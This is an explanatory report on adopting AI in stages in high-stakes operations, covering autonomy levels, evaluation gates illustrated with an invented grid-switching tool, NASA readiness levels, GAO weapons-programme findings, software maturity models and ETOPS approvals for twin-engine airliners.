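# Adopting AI in stages in high-stakes operations: autonomy levels, evaluation gates and maturity models

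## What is staged when AI is adopted in stages

Staged adoption means bringing an AI system into an operation in steps. At first the system has no influence on events. It gains authority, or a wider range of cases, only when evidence from one step has satisfied the people who must approve the next. Hospitals, airlines, and operators of nuclear plants, power grids and roads all use some version of this. A stage is a period in which the system has a fixed amount of authority, a fixed scope and a fixed kind of supervision. A gate is the decision that lets the system move from one stage to another.

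### Why operators go by steps

Organizations adopt most software less formally. An online shop can test whether a new recommendation engine sells more shoes by switching it on for a tenth of its customers. The shop can switch it off on Friday if sales fall, so the worst outcome is a week of poor sales.

A power-grid operator cannot learn from failure in that way. When a transmission line carries too much power, protective equipment may disconnect it. Its load then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload too. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues warn in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) that such a chain can end in a large-scale blackout. Their group includes staff of the grid operators TenneT and RTE and of the Swiss railway SBB, so the warning comes partly from the industry itself.

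A free trial would also teach less than it seems to. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems cope with variation that resembles their training data, while the events that damage infrastructure most tend to be cascades and surprises that nobody modelled. A month without such an event therefore reveals little about how the system would handle one. Staging has the same problem, since a system can spend a year under careful supervision and never meet the kind of event that matters most.

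Leyli-abadi and colleagues want AI tools to be introduced incrementally, partly so that control-room operators can learn what a tool does well and trust it to the right degree. In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) questioned 15 Nordic grid operators, who saw automation as essential but worried about its reliability, the stress and the skills it would demand. Past experience with too many tools, and with outdated ones, contributed to their hesitation. The sample is small, but the complaint about tools is believable.

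### Four things that move separately

Someone who calls an AI system "advanced" or "mature" may mean any of these:

- how far anyone has proved the technology, which is what NASA's nine technology readiness levels rate;
- how orderly and controlled the organisation's way of working is, which is the business of maturity models;
- how much of a task the AI decides or does without a person, which is its autonomy level;
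- how many cases the AI touches, and under what conditions.

Progress on one of these is easy to mistake for progress on another, especially when a technique has an impressive test score. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans, 2020) describes a software agent trained to run a simulated grid using only switching. The agent learned from a single scenario and then kept the grid going for a simulated week in 965 of 1,000 others. The simulated grid had 14 nodes, and the agent had no authority over any real one. If real weeks resembled the simulated ones, 35 failures in 1,000 would mean nearly two a year.

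Wide use does not show how well proven a technology is, either. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found that 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States had tools for optimising switching that were partly developed and operational. It still judged the technology to be at an early stage.

GridOptions, a tool in TenneT's control room, has got further than most. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how it recommends switching actions to operators a day ahead or within the day. Operators use it with real inputs, but it cannot carry out the actions itself. Its scope is also narrow, because the developers limited the first version so they could build and release it quickly. Leyli-abadi and colleagues add that the tool still needs a measure of its own uncertainty and tests of its robustness.

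Conversely, a system can have a great deal of authority over very little. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for balancing load within milliseconds, where people are too slow to act, provided the design includes safeguards. The system makes each tiny adjustment without human approval.

As for the organisation, an expert cited in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey finding. But if it is even roughly right, many companies could buy an excellent tool and still be unable to tell, after a bad switching action, whether the model, the data or the operator was at fault, and more testing of the tool would not solve that problem.

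### The sequence, followed through one invented tool

In a substation, power lines meet at heavy conductors called busbars. An operator can open and close switches to change which lines connect to which busbar, and this changes how power flows through the grid. Switching can relieve an overloaded line without paying a power station to change its output. Viebahn and colleagues consider it a largely unused resource because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly with the number of switches. With 40 switches, each either open or closed, there are 2⁴⁰ arrangements, or about a trillion. No operator can search that many by hand, which makes the task attractive for AI.

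In the rest of this example, the tool and its numbers are invented. A grid company acquires software that proposes switching actions for a region with 30 substations.

Staged adoption begins with tests on past records. Engineers take two years of stored grid data containing 600 overloads, run the tool on each one, and use a simulator to calculate whether its proposal would have cleared the overload without causing another. None of the proposals reach the control room. The simulator is the weak point of these tests, because the records show only what happened after the operators' own actions, not what would have happened after the tool's.

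The next stage is shadow running, also known as a silent trial or shadow mode. The tool receives live measurements, and engineers record its outputs without using them. This reveals faults that did not show up in tidy records. Some measurements arrive late. Some proposals rely on a switch that a maintenance crew has locked open, and others appear four minutes after the operator has solved the problem.

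At the advisory stage, the AI's proposals appear on the operator's screen and a person decides every case. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* describes a 2022 demonstration in which software monitors the grid, the assistant offers candidate actions with their likely effects, and nothing happens until the operator confirms one. GridOptions presents several plans with the points for and against each, to discourage people from blindly following a single recommendation or dismissing it out of hand. Advisory use is also about as far as large American grid operators say they want to go in real-time operation. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents AI in the Texas control room as a source of insights and recommendations. The chief strategy officer at PJM, another large American operator, was blunter in October 2026: "We're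 not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*).

The invented company then moves to a supervised stage, where the tool operates the switches itself. At first, an operator checks each action as it happens. Later, the operator watches the region as a whole and can stop the tool or reverse what it did. Sharma and Pursiainen regard the distinction between requiring an operator's approval and only allowing an override as crucial. It matters because an operator who does nothing leaves the grid unchanged at the advisory stage but lets the switch move at the supervised stage.

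Under sampled review, the tool acts alone, and engineers later check one action in 20, plus every action followed by an alarm. The sample is partly meant to catch drift, a change over time in inputs or setting that makes earlier test results a poor guide. For example, three new wind farms in the region would cause drift.

Under bounded autonomy, the tool works without routine review of single actions, but only inside its operational domain, which is the set of conditions and cases in which the company allows it to work. Here the domain covers the 30 substations, in ordinary weather, with measurements less than ten seconds old and no more than two switching actions an hour. Outside those limits, the job passes to a fallback, which is the person, procedure or simpler system that also takes over when the AI fails or someone switches it off. In this company, the fallback is an operator with a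 list of standard switching plans. This fallback can become less reliable over time. Leyli-abadi and colleagues name loss of skill among the risks of working with AI, and an operator who has not planned a switching action for two years is a weaker safeguard than they appear to be on paper.

A company does not have to reach the last stage. Sharma and Pursiainen treat the forms of oversight as complementary, so one operator may use several at once. They would require human approval for restoring service, where an error can do major harm, but accept supervision from a distance in steady operation. The hypothetical tool could therefore handle routine overloads alone for years and still only give advice when the company restores the grid after a blackout.

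### What a gate consists of

A gate has five parts. The example is the invented company's gate between the advisory and supervised stages.

| Part | What it fixes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The exact new permission | May the tool carry out routine switching in the 30 substations while an operator watches? |
| Evidence | The records that bear on the question | Six months of advisory use, including winter; every refusal by an operator, with the reason; drills in taking back control |
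| Threshold | The result that counts as a pass, set beforehand | At least 98% of proposals clear the overload in simulation; no accepted proposal causes a new one; operators regain control within two minutes in every drill |
| Who decides | The person who can say no | The head of grid operations, on the advice of a safety engineer from outside the project; the vendor has no vote |
| Step-back rule | The condition that returns the system to an earlier stage | One new overload caused by the tool returns it to the advisory stage; any change to the model returns it to shadow running |

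The threshold has to be set before the evidence is collected, because the team collecting it has a stake in the result. A team that has spent two years on a tool and sees 96% will find reasons why 96% is close enough, and some of those reasons may be good. The step-back rule also has to be set in advance, because the day of an incident is a poor time to start negotiating how bad an incident must be to trigger it.

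Real plans are often vaguer than this. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would allow more advanced forms of interaction with GridOptions only after the current version has sufficiently demonstrated reliability, robustness and explainability. They give no figure for "sufficiently". That may be reasonable in a conceptual paper, but a control-room manager could not use this condition to refuse a request to move to the next stage.

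In many safety-critical industries, decision-makers receive a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the invented gate, the top claim would be that the tool can safely switch in 30 substations while an operator watches. Smaller claims would support it, each with its own test results or records. Sharma and Pursiainen, drawing on recent ISO standards work, suggest including claims that people can monitor the system, interrupt it, and take back control in time. The safety case applies only to the stated use. If the company adds a 31st substation with older equipment, the existing argument does not cover it, even though the software and its authority have not changed.

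### Where autonomy levels came from

The practice of grading a machine's authority goes back to research on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control these vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Fully autonomous robots were out of reach at the time, and Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) explain in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation as a way to gain some of the benefits without full autonomy.

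The ten levels are now known mostly from a condensed list. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person. The invented tool's advisory stage falls within levels 2 to 5, and a supervised stage with a veto would be level 6. Shadow running has no level of its own, because an operator who never sees the outputs is still at level 1.

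The title of Sheridan and Verplank's table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole jobs. Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan's remark that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. They also doubt that a higher level always means more power for the machine. At level 3, the computer narrows the options to a few. If the person has no other way of knowing what the options were, the computer has already made most of the decision, as when a grid tool displays three switching plans out of a trillion.

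*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses part of this problem by rating automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. At its advisory stage, the invented tool rates high on gathering and analysis, around the middle on deciding, and at the bottom on acting, which is more informative than "level 4". Johnson and colleagues objected that four ratings still leave out how the person and the machine depend on each other. Jamieson and Skraaning also accept that such models may not describe what operators do in complex real systems.

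New scales still appear despite the criticism. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) sets out five levels, defined by authority over four dimensions of a process, and draws on the model from 2000. The more serious gap for staged adoption is that the ten levels describe who decides and who acts but include no test that a system must pass before it moves from one level to the next.

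## Readiness and maturity scales, and what programme records say of them

Each level of a readiness scale has a test, which a technology passes by working in stated conditions. NASA's scale is the most copied. American auditors have spent 27 years recording what happens to weapons programmes that start with technology low on the scale, so the scale can be checked against their records.

### NASA's nine levels

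According to NASA, its researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first technology readiness scale in 1974. It had seven levels, which the agency did not formally define until 1989. The nine-level version followed in the 1990s. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) describes the nine levels and gives an example of each.

| Level | What someone must have shown | Example from Mankins |
|---|---|---|
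| 1 | Basic principles | How a new fibre's strength varies with temperature |
| 2 | A practical use, still speculative | Thin-film devices made from a new superconductor |
| 3 | The key idea, by analysis and laboratory work | Hydrogen propellant brought to the required state in a laboratory |
| 4 | Components working together in a laboratory | Control software on a bench, with simulated vehicle inputs |
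| 5 | Components working in a relevant environment | A solar array in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight |
| 6 | A prototype or model of the system working in a relevant environment | A small working radiator flown on a Space Shuttle |
| 7 | A prototype at or near full scale, working in space | The Mars Pathfinder rover, as a trial for later rovers |
| 8 | The finished system, qualified by test | A new control algorithm tested on the Hubble telescope in orbit |
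| 9 | The finished system, proven in real missions | A new AI tool running in mission control |

Most disputes concern levels 4 to 7, where the test environment changes. In a laboratory, engineers may wire parts together by hand and feed them simulated inputs. A relevant environment reproduces the conditions of real use that could make the technology fail. This definition follows GAO's *TRA Guide*, a 2020 handbook on readiness assessments from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. For the invented switching tool of the previous section, those conditions would include late measurements and switches that a crew has locked open. An operational environment is the place where the system will work. Mankins wrote "space" at level 7, but NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* uses the broader term, which also fits a hospital ward or a control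 room.

Level 9 requires less operating experience than it seems to. Mankins places it at about the end of bug fixing after launch, and estimates the cost of reaching it as that of a launch plus 30 days of operations. A system can therefore get the top rating before it has run long enough to reveal a fault that appears once a year. Regulators wanted far longer records of engine failures before they let twin-engine airliners fly farther from the nearest airport.

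NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, has assessors break a system into subsystems and components, rate each one, and give the whole system the lowest rating. A spacecraft with nine parts at level 9 and one at level 2 is therefore at level 2. Averaging the ratings would give 8.3 and hide the fact that the spacecraft might not work. The average also has no clear meaning, because the levels only give an order, and nobody has shown that the distance from 2 to 3 equals the distance from 8 to 9. By the same rule, a patient monitor with proven sensors, a proven display and an AI model tested only on stored records rates no higher than the model.

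The scale does not specify which level is enough. In the late 1990s, the Air Force Research Laboratory accepted level 6 for launching a weapons programme and level 7 for starting full engineering development, while most leading commercial firms wanted level 8 before putting a technology into a product. Under a later American law, according to GAO, a major defence programme may not enter engineering development until the responsible official certifies, after an independent review, that its technology has worked in a relevant environment.

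### What auditors found in weapons programmes

The evidence behind such gates begins with GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999). GAO examined 23 technologies, 19 from five weapons programmes and four from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. It asked each technology's managers to rate how ready the technology was when it joined its product, and the ratings ran from level 2 to level 9. GAO gave cost and schedule results for four products.

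| Product | Levels of key technologies at the start | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8 | None | None |

GAO called maturing a technology before product development "perhaps the most important determinant" of a product's success. The Army launched a programme to build a submunition that would find tanks by their sound. The acoustic sensor existed only in paper studies at the time, and the Army built no prototype of it for more than six years. Ford kept voice-activated controls in research for over a decade and brought them into the Jaguar's development in 1995, at technology readiness level 8.

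Four products are not enough to support that conclusion. The two that ran into trouble were Army weapons, while the other two were commercial products from Ford and Hughes, so any other difference between the Army and those companies could explain the results. Possible explanations include annual budgets, shifting requirements and the difficulty of building an attack helicopter. GAO noted that changes to Comanche's scope, funding and pace had added to its cost growth. Two weapons programmes that had matured their technologies first, a submarine and an amphibious vehicle, were within 15% of their cost and schedule estimates. This supports GAO's conclusion, though both programmes were still early in development.

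Hindsight may also have biased the ratings. A manager whose helicopter is years late knows which parts caused trouble, and may remember them as less ready than they seemed at the time. GAO chose the firms for their success in developing advanced products quickly, and chose some programmes that had run into problems and some that had not. Because these cases were not drawn at random, they can illustrate a pattern but cannot be used to estimate how likely an immature technology is to cause an overrun.

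The report's most persuasive comparison is between four technologies in the Comanche programme, which had the same customer and went through the same budget changes. The engine and rotor started at level 5, had fewer problems, and contributed little to the overruns. The integrated avionics and the infrared sensor started at level 3 and had still not passed level 5 about ten years later. However, new avionics may be harder to develop than a new rotor, whatever the starting level.

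The clean schedules at Ford and Hughes also leave out the more than ten years that both companies' technologies spent in research, because delay is counted only once product development begins. GAO would reply that those years are cheap, since keeping a small laboratory team waiting for an answer costs far less than keeping a large engineering force waiting. Industry experts told the auditors that fixing a problem before product development costs about a tenth as much as fixing it afterwards. That figure is an estimate rather than a measurement, but the difference in team size makes a large saving plausible.

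Later reports covered more programmes. In *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), GAO reviewed 52 and found that research and development costs had grown by an average of 34.9% in programmes that began with immature technologies, against 4.8% in those that began with mature ones. A year later, GAO assessed 62 weapon systems and found that only 16% had fully mature technologies at the start of development.

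These larger samples avoid comparing helicopters with cars, but they do not remove the effect of a programme's ambition. A programme whose product must see further or fly more quietly than anything before it will probably rely on unproven technology and will probably be harder in every other respect. The *TRA Guide* adds that managers sometimes accept immature technology because its promised performance helps them win funding. The same managers have a reason to submit low cost estimates. Since auditors measure cost growth against an estimate, programmes with optimistic estimates would show more growth even if the immature technology did no harm.

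To establish cause, researchers would have to compare similar programmes that started at different levels for reasons unrelated to ambition or optimism, ideally because the levels were assigned at random. No defence ministry is likely to agree to that. The figures are still a good warning, because programmes with low ratings tend to get into trouble, whatever the reason. But a programme that waits for level 7 will not necessarily save 30 percentage points of cost growth. The figures also cover money and time, not accidents, so a hospital cannot conclude from them that an AI model at level 7 will harm fewer patients than one at level 5.

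Warnings about immature technology help only if someone acts on them. Future Combat Systems was an Army plan for 14 weapon systems joined by an information network. GAO reported in 2008 that 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature halfway through development, after five years and $12 billion. The programme was cancelled in 2011. In July 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some fast-track programmes had again begun with technology that needed more time. GAO recommended that such programmes start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The Defense Department agreed, as it generally had with similar advice in 1999.

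### Complaints about the levels, and the replies

For *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015) interviewed staff at seven organisations and identified 15 difficulties that engineers have with the scale. They grouped these under system complexity, planning and review, and the validity of the ratings.

The complaint about complexity is that ratings of separate parts do not show whether the parts work together. NASA's handbook addresses this by giving a unit a lower rating than its elements if engineers have never joined them together. How much lower depends on how complex the engineers judge the integration to be, which leaves the rating open to the complaint that it is subjective. Sauser and colleagues proposed a separate scale in 2006 for the connections between technologies, and a formula that combines it with the readiness levels. The formula multiplies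 rankings as if they were measurements, which is no better than averaging them.

On subjective scoring, NASA (2023) acknowledged that its own definitions had been unclear, open to different readings, and spread over several documents. GAO's 1999 report contains an unintended example of the problem. It explains the scale with an airborne radio that reaches level 5 when hand-built versions of its parts work together, and level 6 when a generic model works in a laboratory. Mankins's descriptions would put that model at about level 4 unless the laboratory simulates flight. The two official documents, published four years apart, therefore differ by about two levels at the point where the Air Force's laboratory would have let a programme begin.

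The usual remedy is a better procedure. NASA wants assessors to agree on terms such as "relevant environment" before they rate anything, and to include experienced people from a range of backgrounds. The *TRA Guide* calls for an independent team to verify the test results, and for a final report that includes any written disagreement from management. These steps should stop a project from assessing itself, but assessors will still have to judge, without a measurement, whether something is "close enough to a prototype".

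The written rules take some account of a change of setting, although critics also complain that the scale ignores it. When a project reuses a proven system in a new design and a new environment, NASA initially drops its rating from 9 to 5. Further analysis may raise it to 6 or 7 if the new setting is close to the old one. Mankins similarly has a new engine for an existing launch vehicle start again lower on the scale. If hospitals followed NASA's rule, an AI model proven in one hospital would start at level 5 in the next.

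The rule works only when someone notices that the setting has changed. A team sending an old camera to Mars knows that Mars is different, but a hospital may not know that a laboratory has begun reporting a blood test slightly differently, or that a nearby clinic has closed and its patients now come to the emergency department. The *TRA Guide* puts the shelf life of a rating at one to six months, depending on how fast the technology evolves. If a vendor updates its model every month, some ratings will be out of date before a committee reviews them.

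Another limitation is that a level records what a technology has done, not how hard the next step will be. One component at level 5 may be six months from level 6, while another may be six years away. NASA adds a second assessment, the Advancement Degree of Difficulty, to estimate the work, cost and time needed to reach the next level. A hospital manager choosing between two AI tools at the same level would need that estimate more than the rating.

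### The Capability Maturity Model

In GAO's successful cases from 1999, product managers could refuse a technology. Ford's Jaguar team turned down a night-vision system at readiness level 8 because it missed its cost target, while the manager of the Army's submunition had to accept technologies that arrived with little information about their readiness. No rating of a technology can record this power to refuse, because the power belongs to the organisation, which is what maturity models assess.

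The best known of these models is the Capability Maturity Model. In the 1980s the US Air Force wanted a way to judge software contractors before hiring them, and it turned to the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Watts Humphrey, who had come from IBM, led the work there. He set out five levels in *Managing the Software Process* (1989), and the institute published the model in 1991.

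- At level 1, initial, success depends on talented individuals, and few people can predict when anything will be finished.
- At level 2, repeatable, projects control their requirements, plans and software versions well enough to repeat an earlier success on similar work.
- At level 3, defined, the whole organisation has a standard written way of working, which each project adapts.
- At level 4, managed, staff measure the process and the product and use the numbers to keep both within limits.
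- At level 5, optimizing, they use those measurements to find the causes of defects and change the process.

To reach a given level, an organisation must meet the goals of that level and every level below it. A company with excellent statistics but no control over its software versions stays at level 1, much as a spacecraft takes the rating of its least ready part.

*Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement* (Herbsleb et al., 1994) reports early results from 13 organisations that were using the model to improve. Their median productivity gain was 35% a year, and defects reported after release fell by a median of 39% a year. But the organisations supplied these figures themselves, and a company whose improvement programme had failed had little reason to take part.

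Diaz and Sligo (1997), in *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola*, compared 34 projects within one division of the company. Projects at maturity level 2 had 890 defects per million lines of code, adjusted for programming language, compared with 411 at level 3, 205 at level 4 and 126 at level 5. Productivity was about a fifth lower at level 3 than at level 2, then far higher at level 4, so a manager who stopped at level 3 could reasonably have concluded that the programme was a waste of money.

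Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) offered an explanation for this kind of pattern in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development*. They studied 30 software products from one large firm and separated two effects that simpler comparisons combine. Higher maturity directly increased effort, because reviews, measurements and documents take work. It also went with fewer defects, which meant less rework. The second effect was larger, so overall a 1% rise in maturity went with roughly 0.3% less development time and 0.2% less effort.

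This study is stronger than the early survey because staying within one firm removes some differences between employers. However, it does not account for other changes over time. A firm that spends years climbing the levels also gains experienced staff and better tools, which could reduce defects even if the model had no effect. *Quantifying the Effects of Process Improvement on Effort* (Clark, 2000) used a broader sample of 161 projects and tried to allow for other influences. One step up the scale was associated with 4% to 11% less effort, a worthwhile saving but much smaller than 35% a year.

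The most useful result for safety may come from level 5, the top of the scale, where the number of defects was much less predictable than effort or development time. *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* (Agrawal and Chari, 2007) examined 37 level 5 projects from four organisations. Its statistical models predicted effort and development time to within about 12% on average, but their predictions of the number of defects were off by about 49%.

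All these studies have a selection problem. Organisations choose whether to pursue a high level, and those that do tend to have money, patient managers and customers who care about quality. Well-run companies also find the assessment easier to pass. Some of the difference between levels would therefore exist even if the maturity model had not changed how anyone worked.

Companies also came to want the rating itself, because government buyers used it when choosing contractors. James Bach, a software tester, complained in *The Immaturity of the CMM* (1994) that the model encouraged companies to replace the goal of better software with the goal of a higher level, which he called "level envy". His complaint was fair, since a company can write a procedure for every activity before an assessment and ignore them all afterwards. Motorola's defect counts are harder to explain this way because they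 measure the software itself, but a buyer who sees only the rating cannot tell a company that improved its software from one that only wrote procedures.

### Readiness scales made for AI

AI now has both readiness and maturity scales. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts NASA's scale to software that learns from data, with ten levels from 0 to 9. Levels 0 to 2 cover theory and small experiments. At level 3 engineers write proper prototype code, and at level 4 the team must show the technique working on real data from its intended use. At level 5 the work passes from research to product development. Engineers bring the code up to product quality at level 6 and integrate it with existing systems at level 7. Level 8 includes shadow running and ends with the decision whether to deploy. At level 9 the system is in use, and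 the team monitors it for drift.

Each level ends with a review, and the reviewers change as the work changes. The head of a research group can approve level 0 alone. Engineers join the review at level 3, level 6 requires a legal compliance check, and the level 8 panel represents everyone with a stake in the system. As under NASA's rule, a system gets the same rating as its lowest-rated part.

The scale differs from NASA's mainly in treating a return to an earlier level, known as a switchback, as normal. A team that switches back from level 5 to level 3 loses the higher rating and must pass the intervening reviews again. Once a system is in use, any change to a component sends it back to level 7 or earlier. In one case, a tool for finding defects in metal surfaces, the data varied enough between sites to upset the balance between false alarms and missed defects. The team added a check for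 this to its routine tests. In another, a network of cameras that looks for meteors, early work had to separate meteors from clouds, aircraft and the eyes of cats looking into the lens. Later, stations in Australia and New Zealand reported fireflies as meteors. Testing on the original stations' images would not have revealed that, so a rule that allows for problems after deployment makes sense.

The abstract calls the method "proven", which is too strong. The evidence is five projects, described by people who helped design the scale. They often write that a team would probably have missed a problem without the levels. They may be right, but checking this would require comparing the number of failures in similar projects run with and without the levels. The scale also leaves out an important part of a gate. It recommends shadow running "for a period of time" before deployment, and a hospital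 still has to decide whether that means a week or a year, and how many errors are too many.

A group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, concluded that one scale was not enough. In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) argue that ordinary readiness levels suit hardware, whose size, weight and power engineers can measure. But an autonomous system mainly produces decisions, in circumstances that nobody can list completely. Older scales also assume a human controller, with values and knowledge of the context that a machine does not have. Realistic practice is hard to get too, because engineers cannot fully reproduce space on the ground, and a collision during a trial in orbit could scatter debris that causes further collisions.

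They propose a scale with two dimensions, readiness and trust. They define trustworthiness as a system's real competence, given its authority and the consequences of its actions, and distinguish it from the trust people place in the system. The distinction matters because people can trust a system too much or too little. They tend to assume that automation is perfect, then lose confidence quickly after an error. One pilot in a cited study said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch a system off. Operators with a heavy workload may also rely on an automated assistant that they do not trust.

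Adding trust brings in whether the people responsible for a system will use it sensibly, which NASA's scale leaves out. But a pleasant display and a year without incidents can increase operators' trust without making the system any more competent, so a gate that counted trust as progress could let a weak system through. Hobbs and colleagues drew on other readiness scales and on research into trust, neither of which records how rated spacecraft later behaved. A proper test would involve rating many autonomous spacecraft before launch and following them for years, but trials in orbit are so expensive that a large enough sample is a long way off.

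### Maturity models made for AI

MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, published an AI Maturity Model in 2023 for organisations that want to adopt AI. It covers six areas: responsible use, strategy and resources, organisation, technology, data, and performance. These divide into 20 dimensions, each with five levels from initial to optimized. Staff answer a questionnaire, and their answers show where the organisation is weak. For example, an agency might find that it has bought good computers but that nobody knows where its data came from.

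MITRE modelled its levels on the Capability Maturity Model, but the evidence for the older model does not apply to them. Harter and colleagues counted defects in software that a firm had written itself. A hospital that buys an AI model may never see its code, and is worried about missed diagnoses rather than bug reports. The score is a reasonable guide to what an organisation should work on next. Using it to forecast safety would require comparing scores with later incidents, and the studies of software firms cannot replace that comparison.

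Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO* sets out five steps for the grid operators and electricity companies discussed in the previous section. A company first scores the maturity of its current operations from 1 to 5, then matches its problems to possible uses of AI. In the third step, it examines its risks, data, money, staff and rules, and gives each proposed use a risk score from 1 to 45, based on nine kinds of consequence that include safety and continuity of service. It plans the project in the fourth step. In the fifth, it reviews safeguards, such as whether operators can take over without restarting the system and what safe state the system returns to when its outputs go out of bounds.

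A company that answered these questions honestly would know much more about its weaknesses. It would also have to define what a pilot project must achieve before it moves into regular use. But the company scores itself, and Idaho National Laboratory suggests using the first report both to "Justify AI investment" and to decide whether the company is ready to proceed. These uses conflict, and the person filling in the form will often be the person who wants the project.

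The laboratory's description of COGNITO includes no check of its scores against later outages or operator errors. Such a check would be slow, because serious grid failures are rare and a few dozen companies might go years without one. A quicker first test would be to have two teams, one from the company and one from outside, score the same project independently. If one team gave it 12 out of 45 and the other gave it 30, the score would not be ready to guide a decision.

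## Twin-engine airliners and automatic landing: permission widened on operating record

Aviation regulators can compare their approvals with what happened afterwards, because airlines fly so much that even reliable engines stop often enough to count. Since the late 1980s, regulators have used the number of engine stoppages to decide how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport where it could land, under a programme called ETOPS (now short for "extended operations"). They widened permission for automatic landing in a similar way, allowing it in progressively worse weather.

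### From 60 minutes to more than five hours

An airliner that loses one of its two engines can keep flying on the other, but the crew has to land before the second engine also fails. In 1936, American operators of aircraft with two piston engines had to show a usable landing field at least every 100 miles along a route. In 1953, the limit became 60 minutes' flying time for aircraft with two or three engines, and from 1964 it applied only to twins. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, gives this history in *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). Flying time is calculated for still air at the speed the aircraft can hold on one engine.

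From 1977, the FAA let twin-engine airliners in the Caribbean fly up to 75 minutes from a diversion airport. It allowed 120 minutes from June 1985, when airlines wanted to fly twins from the United States to Europe, and raised the maximum to 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 it added a 207-minute allowance over the North Pacific for flights that could not stay within 180 minutes because of weather or airport conditions. The 2007 rule *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* turned this guidance into regulation and made longer diversions possible. *ETOPS*, a guide on the aviation blog AeroSavvy, lists approvals of 330 minutes for the Boeing 777 and 370 for the Airbus A350.

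The FAA introduced a numerical gate only after the first approvals. *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the FAA's proposal for the later rule, explains that between 1985 and 1989 the agency approved aircraft under guidance that set no standard for engine reliability. Under its "fix all problems" approach, engineers traced each engine failure to a cause, and the FAA made the correction a condition of approval. Some airlines objected to the repeated upgrades. The 1988 guidance added a permitted rate of engine shutdowns, which let the FAA monitor safety without requiring a change after every fault. An operator of a new AI system may have to begin the same way, investigating every failure until it knows what rate is achievable.

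ETOPS flights by twin-engine aircraft grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell by more than half. The FAA credits ETOPS with much of this improvement, but it was judging its own programme, and there is no comparison group to separate the effect of ETOPS from general progress in engine design. Still, if engines had become less reliable as permission widened, these figures would have shown it.

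### Two approvals and a rate

The FAA approves the aircraft and the airline separately. The manufacturer applies for approval of a particular aircraft type with a particular engine, and the airline then applies for permission to fly it on long routes. The table combines the shutdown rates in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, part of its design standards, with the experience regulators have normally asked of an airline. The last entry on experience comes from *General Considerations*, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

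| Longest diversion | Permitted shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, worldwide fleet | Airline's experience |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05, with a list of fixes expected to bring it to 0.02 | 12 months with this aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 12 months at 120 minutes |
| 207 minutes, North Pacific only | 0.02 | An existing 180-minute approval |
| Other diversions beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | An existing 180-minute approval |

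A rate of 0.01 means one shutdown in 100,000 engine-hours, or about two in the life of a typical airliner. To measure a rate this low, the FAA wants the worldwide fleet to have accumulated 250,000 engine-hours, though it can accept fewer. EASA normally expects 100,000 hours and 12 months of service for a new engine, and 50,000 hours for one derived from an existing model. It reasons that modern engines have settled to a stable rate by then. The difference between the two regulators' requirements suggests that the amount of experience needed is partly a matter of judgement.

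The airline must show that it can maintain the aircraft, plan for diversions and train its crews, and it usually makes a validation flight. This second approval is necessary because a well-designed engine can still fail after careless maintenance. An approved aircraft's flight manual must state that the design approval is not permission to fly ETOPS routes. Readiness levels and maturity models also separate the technology from the organisation, but with ETOPS regulators can check both against engine failures.

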